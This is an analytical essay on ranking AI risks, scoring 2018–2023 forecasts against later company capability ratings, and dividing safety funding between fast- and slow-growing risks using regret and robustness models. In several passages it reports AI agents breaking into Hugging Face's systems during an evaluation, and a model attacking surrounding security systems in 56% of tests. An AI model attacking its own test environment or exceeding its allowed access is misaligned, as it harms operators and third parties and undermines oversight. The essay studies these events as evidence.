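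Resilience doesn't remove the need for a ranking either, because a government with $1 billion to spend on it must still choose between local newspapers and hospital networks. Some choices also depend on which forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open model releases because they spread power more widely, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance leaves the work neglected, which gives private funders a reason to support it.

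### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. A *Nature* editorial made this argument in 2023, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) favours dealing with the more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources.

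In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how different portrayals of AI affect public concern. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Warnings about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Participants remained more concerned about present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe.

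These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. Budgets and staff time are limited, however, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure them. A researcher can worry about both biased hiring software and engineered viruses but can't work full-time on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

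The evidence about institutions is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute excluded bias from its remit as it gave more weight to weapons and hacking, but probably more because of politics than competition for staff. Funding for work on social harms has also grown, as the $500 million Humanity AI fund shows. Even where spending on catastrophic risks rises and attention to present harms falls, the first may not have caused the second. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same problem with the claim that talk of existential risk drives AI hype, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the extra investment and the extra fear.

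Percentages can mislead here too. If a funder's budget doubles from $10 million to $20 million while the share for present harms falls from 60% to 40%, spending on those harms still rises from $6 million to $8 million. Whether a focus on catastrophe reduced that spending depends on what the funder would have spent on present harms otherwise, which an opinion experiment can't measure.

### Why keep a safety framework narrow?

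Even if slow harms deserve more money, they may not belong in a company's safety framework. A team with 120 days to test a model can spend 40 days on each of the three risk categories OpenAI tracks, but only five days on each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many less severe harms.

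A threshold is also useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. If a company promised to withhold any model that "seriously erodes public trust", staff who wanted to release one could always say it didn't, and no test would prove them wrong. Some slow changes can be measured but still can't guide decisions about releasing a model. If labour's share of American GDP fell from 60% to 50%, thousands of employers and dozens of models would have contributed, and withholding the next model might change very little.

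Governments are better able to act on such a number, through taxes, employment law and public services. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. Because gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event, much of the work to address it has to happen after release, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

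Companies could still do some of the research. For example, a company could use a research category like OpenAI's to study how often customers overrule its models' advice, without promising to block a release based on the results.

The remaining argument for a narrow list is that irreversible harms should come first, because people can correct other mistakes later. This is a good reason to rank an engineered pandemic above a temporary rise in unemployment, but not to rank every sudden harm above every slow one, since some slow harms may also be irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a strict test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Relying on AI or temporarily handing over decisions does not meet that test.

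### When can a slow harm wait?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for postponing most work on slow harms because, once these harms begin, people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. A hypothetical example shows when this is good advice.

Two hypothetical risks each have an expected harm of 100 units over the next ten years. One is a sudden disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause 1,000 units of harm. The other is a slow harm that is certain to add 10 units every year. A funder can afford one project now and another in three years. A project that starts now would halve whichever risk it targets, preventing 50 units of expected harm.

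After three years, 70 units of expected harm remain from each risk. The sudden disaster gives no warning, so a later project still only halves the remaining harm, preventing 35 units. The slow harm has been visible throughout, and if somebody has measured it carefully, a better-designed project might prevent 80% of what remains, or 56 units. But if the slow harm has become irreversible by then, a later project prevents none of it.

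| State of the slow harm after three years | Harm prevented if the sudden risk comes first | Harm prevented if the slow risk comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Measured and still reducible | 50 + 56 = 106 | 50 + 35 = 85 |
| Not measured but still reducible | 50 + 35 = 85 | 50 + 35 = 85 |
| Irreversible | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 + 35 = 85 |

The two risks have the same expected harm throughout, but the best order for addressing them changes. Waiting is wise only if somebody is collecting the information that would justify it and people will still be able to act on that information. In the example, measuring the slow harm is worth 21 units by itself, so a cheap measurement programme should start immediately even if the funder puts the sudden risk first.

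Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. These measures would show how far the change had gone but not whether people could reverse it. To find that out, a government could run trials, such as checking whether a tax office can still work for a month without its AI systems and whether its staff can still explain and overturn those systems' decisions.

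## Which dangerous capability was expected first, and which arrived?

A funder who leaves a risk for later is relying on a forecast of when it will arrive. Several well-known forecasts date from 2018 to 2023, early enough to compare with what happened. Most gave no probability, and some gave no date.

### What the forecasters expected

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) considered how attackers might use AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 contributors described 19 kinds of misuse, including automated hacking, swarms of drones, and disinformation tailored to individual voters in swing districts. They expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. But they wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and they did not rank them or give probabilities.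 None of the 19 involved biological weapons or automating AI research.

The 2018 report cites a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within the next 12 months. This doesn't mean that respondents put the probability at 62%. If those 62% were each 55% sure and the rest were 10% sure, the average probability would be only 38%. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time, though they noted that investigators might struggle to tell such an attack from a human one.

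On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had contributed to the 2018 report, gave a US Senate subcommittee a more specific forecast. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) divided AI risks into three periods. The short-term risks, already present or about to be, were misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. The medium-term risks, two to three years away, were large-scale misuse of science and engineering, "particularly in the domain of biology". He also named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology. The long-term risks came from highly autonomous systems, and he gave no date for them.

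Amodei's main claim was about the steps in making a biological weapon that require expertise nobody can get from Google or a textbook. Anthropic had studied these steps with biosecurity experts for six months and found that the AI systems of 2023 could help with some of them, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate guardrails, AI systems would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026). He gave no numerical probability.

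He reached the date by extrapolation. Amodei measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, that speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency doubled every year:

- slowest growth: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year
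- fastest growth: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

A system's power grows 32-fold in two years at the slowest rate and 8,000-fold in three years at the fastest. Nobody knew how much power a model would need to master a particular laboratory technique, so the forecast depended on Amodei's judgement as well as the trend.

Three months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gave no date or probability. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, dated 25 October 2023 (24 October in the United States).

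Forecasts of AI research automation from this period were even less precise. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which nearly all the AI researchers expected AI to eventually outperform people at every task on the survey's list, and most thought this more likely than not within fifty years. In December 2023 OpenAI warned that a model able to do AI research fully autonomously "could set off an intelligence explosion", but did not predict when. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) lists cyber-offence, persuasion, AI development and self-proliferation among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, but gives no dates, so it cannot be scored either.

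### What the companies announced

The table lists the main capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had reached or might have reached.

| Date | Company and model | Announcement | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards against CBRN misuse | Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High for biology and chemistry | Not definitive |
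| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High for cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Possibly critical for cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical for cybersecurity | Successful attacks in tests |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | AI research acceleration threshold met | Expectations about future models |

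The first entry is worded oddly because of Anthropic's rules at the time. The company had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if it had not yet shown that the model was far enough below one. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic adopted the safeguards before finishing that assessment and said it might remove them if the model did not need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company had begun preparing because it expected near-future models to be increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

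OpenAI was similarly cautious two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines high biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as though it could.

The first high cybersecurity rating was also a precaution, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). Altman made it sound firmer in a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026), that called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who scored a forecast from the post would record as confirmed a capability that OpenAI only suspected.

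Astra is the clearest case because OpenAI published its suspicion and its conclusion separately. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) relied on a few days of tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, it had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and use them to run commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account complete control.

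Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, so OpenAI worried that it might have seen some of the problems during training. Staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. It can't have memorised those two, so using them is good evidence of real skill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra two days after the rating.

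The last entry in the table depends most on expectations. A news story on the trading platform Webull reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but probably not doubling its speed. The company judged that it had not met its threshold, but was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR estimated the same month that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This supports the direction of the change, but does not show that AI alone had doubled the speed of research.

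### Suspected is not the same as demonstrated

Biology was the first dangerous capability that a company suspected. OpenAI gave its first high biology rating almost seven months before its first high cybersecurity rating. The first capability that a company confirmed was cyberattack, since Astra's entry is the only one in the table backed by a demonstration of the capability itself.

A precautionary rating can come much earlier than the capability. Suppose a company's tests are so imprecise that a model estimated to have a quarter of the threshold ability might already have reached the threshold, and that ability doubles every five months. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out the threshold will act ten months before its best estimate reaches it. Amodei's forecast window was only twelve months wide, so whether he was right could depend on which of the two dates is used.

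Later ratings sometimes narrow the gap. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* says that the model, released in November 2025, did not reach the high level for cybersecurity. A model rated critical, as one was in September 2026, must also be past high. If both ratings were correct, OpenAI's models crossed the high threshold between those dates. There is no similar upper limit for biology, because OpenAI has not announced a critical biology rating. It still rated GPT-6.2 Astra high for biology in November 2026, sixteen months after its first high rating in that category, whereas in cybersecurity it went from a first high rating to a first critical one in less than seven months.

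### Other obstacles to scoring

Companies set different thresholds for the same risk. OpenAI's high level for AI research depends on how much a model helps each researcher, while Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast research moves. If every researcher gets excellent help but has to wait for computing power, a company could pass OpenAI's threshold without passing Anthropic's.

Thresholds also change after forecasts are made. In 2023, one of OpenAI's two criteria for critical cyber capability included attacks on "all software projects". Astra's results on a browser and an operating system would not have met that wording, but OpenAI could still have rated Astra critical under the other criterion, which it left almost unchanged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes may be small, but a forecast about "Anthropic's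 threshold" has to specify the version.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help create agreement about risks, because it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. A crossing declared as a precaution is much less useful for this, because a rival can accept that Anthropic was sensible to be careful and still doubt that its own model is dangerous.

OpenAI has had no threshold for persuasion since April 2025, so persuasion could not have appeared in the table of ratings, however persuasive the models became. Its absence is therefore not evidence for or against Altman's prediction. Testing that prediction would require definitions of both superhuman persuasion and superhuman general intelligence. Superhuman persuasion could perhaps be defined as changing more minds than the best human persuaders do in the same experiment.

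A capability can also arrive without the harm. Amodei's claim can be true even if nobody carries out a biological attack, and the guardrails he asked for would make an attack less likely. Harm can occur before a developer rates any of its models critical, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Astra was not involved in that break-in.

### How the predictions did

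| Prediction | Deadline | Probability given | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues: attackers use AI to automate hacking | Plausible by February 2023 | None | Models could do little hacking in 2023 and a great deal by 2026 | Right kind of threat, about three years early |
| Brundage and colleagues: disinformation personalised for individual voters | Plausible by February 2023 | None | No clear effect on the 2024 elections, and personalising barely helped in experiments | Possible, but less useful than expected |
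| Amodei: AI can supply all the missing steps for a biological attack, without guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 | "Substantial risk" | Two companies added safeguards as a precaution in May and July 2025 | Timing good, full claim unproven |
| Amodei: similar misuse may be possible in cybersecurity | July 2025 to July 2026 | None | High rating in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's attacks in April, critical rating in September | Mostly right |
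| Amodei: problems controlling autonomous systems come later | None | None | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face by early August 2026 | Order right, but the gap was very short |
| Altman: superhuman persuasion before superhuman general intelligence | None | None | Nobody has agreed on a test for either | No score possible |
| Survey of AI researchers: AI outperforms people at every task surveyed | About 2067 | Over 50% | Not yet | Still open |

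Amodei's biology forecast deserves the most credit. He predicted a time window, and near its start two companies, OpenAI and his own company, Anthropic, independently decided to strengthen their biological safeguards. OpenAI's decision is better evidence because he had no control over it. A company whose chief executive has warned the Senate about biological risks is more likely to test for them, and perhaps to rate them cautiously.

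Even a firm answer about biology would not give Amodei a proper score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. "Substantial risk" could mean 20% to one reader and 60% to another:

| Meaning of "substantial risk" | Score if it happened | Score if it did not |
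|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A forecast of 60% was much better than one of 20% if the event happened, and much worse if it did not. Amodei's defenders and critics can each choose the meaning that suits them after learning the outcome.

### Did they get the order, the dates or the harm wrong?

Amodei's order was roughly right. He put biology and cyberattack ahead of autonomy, and the companies' ratings came in that order if AI research automation counts as autonomy, as it did in OpenAI's 2023 framework. But a random ordering of the three would also put autonomy last a third of the time. If a skilled forecaster would do so 80% of the time, someone who began undecided between skill and luck should now put the probability of skill at only about 71%. Amodei also understated cyberattack, mentioning it as a suspicion after several paragraphs on biology. It then advanced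 further than biology by OpenAI's ratings.

The 2018 report expected hacking too early, if "plausible" meant probable, while most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected biological capabilities too late, by at least five years for the virology test. Predictions made a few months ahead did better. OpenAI's November 2025 system card predicted that its models would cross the high cybersecurity threshold "in the near future", and the company announced a high rating eleven weeks later. That was easier to forecast because OpenAI could see its next models in development and would decide the rating itself.

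A fictional scenario from 2018 comes close to what happened in 2026. It has the sequence right but gives defenders too long a head start. In it, large companies and parts of Western governments use neural networks to find flaws in their own software, and criminals adopt the methods "after a year or two". The criminals then infect hundreds of millions of devices and charge owners €300 to recover their data. In 2026, the restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a similar head start, but AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on hacking.

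The largest errors were about the kind of harm. Many people in 2023 and early 2024 expected the first serious damage from persuasion to be political, but the chatbot harms that drew lawsuits and regulation in 2025 and 2026 came from private conversations. Amodei's short-term list included misinformation and propaganda but not emotional dependence or sycophancy. The 2018 report came closer to the mechanism. It described how chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations, but it assumed a criminal would be running the chatbot. Its definition of malicious use excluded unintended harms.

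Autonomy also arrived in an unexpected way. Amodei's long-term worries included people misusing highly autonomous systems, and the systems themselves making catastrophic mistakes. The Hugging Face attack began as an ordinary cyber evaluation. OpenAI later built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. When told to develop exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried this in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. A more capable model evidently doesn't have to misbehave more often, so a forecast based on capability alone would have wrongly predicted an increase in this risk.

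Ranking dangerous capabilities by documented harm produces a very different order from ranking them by company rating. Families' allegations about chatbots came first, then AI-assisted cyberattacks, while the evidence on biology still consists of tests, trials and forecasts. If the question is when people start to suffer, Amodei was right to put misinformation and other social harms in the earliest period, though he expected a different kind of social harm.

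### Does hindsight favour the predictions people remember?

Luck probably explains some of the correct predictions about which danger would arrive first. If 100 commentators each pick one of five dangers at random, about 20 of them will be right, and journalists will quote those 20. The other 80 might have reasoned just as well or better.

A long list of possibilities has a similar advantage. Brundage and colleagues listed 19 kinds of misuse to show a range of threats. A reader in 2026 can easily find several that look prophetic, such as automated discovery of software flaws, and overlook others, such as swarms of drones. The University of Cambridge announced the report as a forecast that cybercrime and the misuse of drones would grow rapidly over the next ten years, although the report itself looked five years ahead and disclaimed definitive forecasts. The longer period gave cybercrime until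 2028 to grow, which makes that part of the forecast almost certain to come true.

Brundage and colleagues suggested in the 2018 report that AI would progress fastest on tasks with quick signals of success, plentiful examples or accurate simulations. This passage is less famous but has held up better, and it is close to the modern explanation of why AI improves quickly at verifiable tasks. It gave readers in 2018 a reason to expect hacking to outpace persuasion, but the report never used it to rank the two.

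Altman's post, by contrast, is short and so vague that almost any unsettling event involving a chatbot could count as a "very strange outcome". It had 3.7 million views by the time the University of Birmingham reproduced it. The post doesn't mention delusions or dependence, though the lawsuits of 2025 make it easy to read as a warning about them. In October 2025, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. That is much closer to what happened, but he said it six months after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering version of ChatGPT.

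Companies could make their next predictions easier to judge. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards. Its "near future" prediction for cybersecurity would have been more useful as, say, a 70% chance that an OpenAI model would meet the April 2025 definition of "high" by 1 March 2026. Companies should also state whether a precautionary rating counts and name someone outside the company to judge the result.

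## Should effort follow the fastest-growing capability or be spread as a hedge?

It will take years to build a long record of well-scored forecasts. Until then, funders, institutes and companies have to divide their effort using trends that may not last. They can put most of it into the fastest-growing capability, probably cyberattack in 2026, or keep some for capabilities that seem to be growing slowly now but could matter more later.

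### The case for following the trend

A fast-growing capability leaves little time to prepare. Open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking by only a few months, so defensive work that starts next year may come too late, while delaying work on a slower-growing risk might do little harm. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes that gap as "growing fast", but finds it across several risks, so it doesn't support prioritising cyber defence alone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building test facilities too early.

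Fast-growing capabilities also tend to produce concrete threats and measurable progress. A funder can check whether patches reach users sooner, but would struggle to show that a grant had made voters harder to manipulate. Companies also respond to concrete threats. In August 2026, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack and the early signs of Astra's hacking ability had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards.

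### The case for hedging

The fastest-growing capability may not stay the fastest-growing or the most important. Within months, the estimated doubling time for cyber skills fell from eight months to 4.7, and a trend that can speed up that much could also slow down. Hacking could also become less important, even as models get better at it, if defenders fix enough software. A new training method could suddenly make chatbots much more persuasive.

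Governments have prepared for the wrong danger before. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the government thought it needed.

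A funder can move money in a week, but it takes much longer to train an experienced virologist or build a team that knows how to run persuasion experiments. Monitoring a slow-growing capability can be cheap by comparison. For example, paying 2,000 people $10 each to take part in a persuasion experiment costs $20,000, plus staff time. Each extra dollar spent on cyber defence also achieves less as funding there grows.

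### A model with two risks

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between risk A, which is growing fast, and risk B, which is growing slowly. Each risk has a weight, which measures how much good a given amount of work on it does. The weights depend on whether the current trend holds.

| | Probability | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 75% | 8 | 2 |
| Trend reverses | 25% | 3 | 7 |
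| Expected weight | | 6.75 | 3.25 |

The expected weight of A is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.75, and B's is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25.

If returns are linear, the last million dollars does as much good as the first. The whole budget should then go to A as long as the trend has more than a 40% chance of holding, because each million does more expected good there than it would if spent on B. Below 40%, the whole budget should go to B.

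Diminishing returns change the answer. With logarithmic returns, the good done is:

(weight of A × ln a) + (weight of B × ln b)

Here a and b are the millions spent on each risk, and ln is the natural logarithm. The next million does 6.75 ÷ a units of good if it goes to A and 3.25 ÷ b if it goes to B. The best split makes these two amounts equal, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving money. That gives $67.5 million to A and $32.5 million to B. If the funder were certain that the trend would hold, the weights would be 8 and 2, and the split would be $80 million to A and $20 million to B.

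Regret measures how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. If the trend reverses, the best split would have been 30 to 70, so the regrets are:

- 80 to 20: 3 × ln(30/80) + 7 × ln(70/20) ≈ 5.8
- 67.5 to 32.5: 3 × ln(30/67.5) + 7 × ln(70/32.5) ≈ 2.9

If the trend holds, the 80 to 20 split has zero regret, and the hedged split has a regret of 8 × ln(80/67.5) + 2 × ln(20/32.5) ≈ 0.4.

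In budget terms, after a reversal, the funder who had been certain would have needed 79% more money to do as much good as the best split, and the hedged funder would have needed 34% more. If the trend holds, hedging is equivalent to losing about 4% of the budget. That is a small loss to accept in order to reduce a much larger one that has a one-in-four chance of happening.

The probability has only a modest effect on the split. Each change of ten percentage points moves $5 million, so a funder who gave the trend a 90% chance would split the money 75 to 25. The choice of curve matters more. On the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, about $87 million would go to A. A logarithmic curve also guarantees B some money, because it makes the first dollar spent on a risk enormously valuable.

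Other funders' spending can reverse the advice. If they already spend $90 million on A and $10 million on B, this funder's $100 million will bring the total to $200 million, which is best split into $135 million for A and $65 million for B. This funder should therefore give $45 million to A and $55 million to B, even though it expects the trend to hold.

### Minimax regret

The funder may have no good basis for the figure of 75%. The minimax regret rule doesn't need it. Under this rule, the funder chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) sets out the rule but calls regret "loss".

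The table compares possible splits under logarithmic returns.

| Split between A and B | Who would choose it | Regret if the trend holds | Regret if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | Someone certain that the trend will hold | 0 | 5.8 |
| 67.5 to 32.5 | Someone who gives the trend a 75% chance | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 55.5 to 44.5 | Someone using minimax regret | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50 to 50 | Someone using maximin | 1.9 | 0.8 |

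Maximin is a more pessimistic rule that selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. It does not account for regret, which is how much better the funder could have done in each case.

Minimax regret favours a split even when returns are linear. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a formula for dividing people between two medical treatments when nobody knows which is better. With this model's weights, it gives B a share of:

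(7 − 3) ÷ [(7 − 3) + (8 − 2)] = 40%

The two brackets are the losses from wrongly choosing A and wrongly choosing B, respectively. Manski argues that splitting makes both errors possible but keeps either from being very large.

The rule's weakness is that it ignores good evidence about probabilities. Savage, whose book first came out in 1954, imagines an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Betting against obsolescence was obviously sensible, but someone following the rule would have tossed a coin to choose a side. In the two-risk model, a funder would choose the minimax-regret split if they gave the trend only a 51% chance. The rule can also be erratic. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example, using average regret, in which a planner rejects three projects but would accept two of them if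 the third were unavailable.

Savage found the minimax rule most acceptable when it guarantees that the loss will be small and serious alternatives risk a much larger one. The two-risk model roughly fits that description, with a guaranteed maximum loss of 1.3 against a possible 5.8. Still, a funder with decent evidence for a 75% chance should use that evidence, and use the minimax split to check how much they could lose if it is wrong.

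### Robust decision making

Two futures are far too few for a real decision. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely each outcome is, or how good it would be. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, and analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of them by the standards of people with different values. Then they search for scenarios where that strategy fails and try to improve it. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes this as a stress test for strategies.

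If a reversal changed the weights to 1 and 9 instead of 3 and 7, the regret from the 67.5 to 32.5 split would rise from 2.9 to 7.3. Moving more money to B now would reduce regret in that scenario but increase it in the others.

It may be better to change the split later. Lempert and colleagues tested their method on sustainable development and found no robust fixed strategy, so they turned to strategies that adapt. An adaptive plan combines hedges against bad outcomes, actions that shape the future, and "signposts", which are observations that should lead planners to change course.

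In the two-risk model, the funder could spend $30 million on A and $20 million on B now, and hold back $50 million until the trend is clear. Regret is then zero whether the trend holds and the reserve goes to A, for a final split of 80 to 20, or it reverses and the reserve goes to B, for a split of 30 to 70. But if late money does only half as much as early money, because training specialists takes time, regret is about 3.0 if the trend holds and 3.1 if it reverses. In that case, the funder would do better to spend everything now on the 67.5 to 32.5 split.

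Mengesha and colleagues applied the same ideas to government planning for AI. They chose deliberately varied scenarios for four kinds of crisis (cyberattack, biological attack, loss of control and concentration of power) and judged which government abilities would help in each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The exception was a rule that counted only actions decisive enough to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems met it in 32%. The results are preliminary, since the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities and at most two people rated each. The method also gives likely and unlikely scenarios equal weight unless the analyst chooses otherwise.

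### Worldview diversification

Some funders disagree about values as well as facts. One might care mainly about preventing mass death and another about preserving democracy. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy put substantial resources behind several such outlooks instead of choosing the one it thought best.

Part of the argument for spreading effort is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that in some areas ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a fixed grant does five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others. Ten grants spread across all ten do 5 + 9 = 14 units, while ten grants to the best do only 5 × 2 = 10. Karnofsky also argues from fairness that people with different values who didn't know which of them would end up rich might agree in advance that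 the rich one should support everyone's most important causes.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now gives differences in values as the main reason for the policy. It accepts that the funder will not maximise its impact by any single standard, and says the funder might choose differently if one worldview became overwhelmingly stronger than the others.

This reasoning is of limited help with A and B. If people agree about which harms are worst and disagree only about which capability will grow, their dispute is factual, and they can handle it with probabilities and diminishing returns. Worldview diversification is more useful for dividing money between sudden catastrophes and slow social harms. Coefficient Giving's four worldviews group global catastrophic risks together, so the policy doesn't settle how to divide money between hacking and biology.

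### What the two-risk model leaves out

The model assumes that A's rise increases only the risk from A. In practice, general improvements in AI can raise several risks at once, as better reasoning helps with both hacking and biology. If continued progress raised B's weight from 2 to 4 in the scenario where the trend holds, A's best share would fall from 67.5% to about 59%. Fast growth in one capability can therefore be a reason to spend more on another.

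Some work also reduces several risks at once. Secure storage of model weights, incident reporting and skilled evaluation staff are useful whichever danger arrives first. Sarma and colleagues recommend such investments, including technical expertise in government and systems for tracking AI progress, because they are valuable on both short and long timelines.

Shared work that helps with four risks is worth funding before specialised work if it is more than a quarter as effective on each risk. This assumes the budget is already well divided, so that the last dollar of specialised work does the same amount of good on every risk. A dollar of shared work that does 30% as much good on each of the four risks then does 120% as much good in total. Evaluation staff could plausibly meet that threshold, but a tool built for tests of hacking ability might not.

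Some risks also take longer to prepare for. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, governments could use some existing institutions against cyber and biological attacks, but had much less in place for loss of control and concentration of power. Preparation for those two may need to start earlier, even if they arrive later.

### A minimum level of monitoring, with triggers

A practical compromise is to put most of the money into fast-growing risks, keep a small team watching each slow-growing one, and decide in advance which results would trigger more funding. The table gives invented examples.

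| Slow area | What to measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Change in opinion a month after talking to each major model | Twice the effect found in 2025 | Double the area's budget for a year |
| Emotional dependence | Share of users showing signs of it after each update | A rise of half within six months | Pay for a randomised trial |
| Dependence of governments on AI | Whether a tax office can work for a month without it | Two failed yearly tests in a row | Fund more staff and backup systems |

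Deciding in advance makes it harder for a funder to explain away an inconvenient result or to chase the latest headline. The trigger also has to come early enough for the response to work. If a capability grows exponentially, the calculation is:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If training a team takes 18 months and the capability doubles every six, the trigger for starting training should be one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then falls to four months, the capability will reach the dangerous level in 12 months, six months before the team is ready. A long lead time is therefore a reason to pay for some of the training before any trigger is reached.

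False alarms are another problem. If each check has a 3% chance of a false alarm, a funder who checks three indicators every quarter has about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second measurement to confirm each alarm would cut that to about 1% if the errors are independent, but it would add some delay.

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for rethinking plans based on long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against automatic tripwires. AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one dramatically changed policy. People argue about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that regulators may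 do better with open-ended standards than with a fixed list of information that must prompt action.

That is a good objection to a trigger that dictates the whole response. It applies less to a trigger that releases reserved money and requires a review within, say, a month, because experts can still decide how to spend the money.

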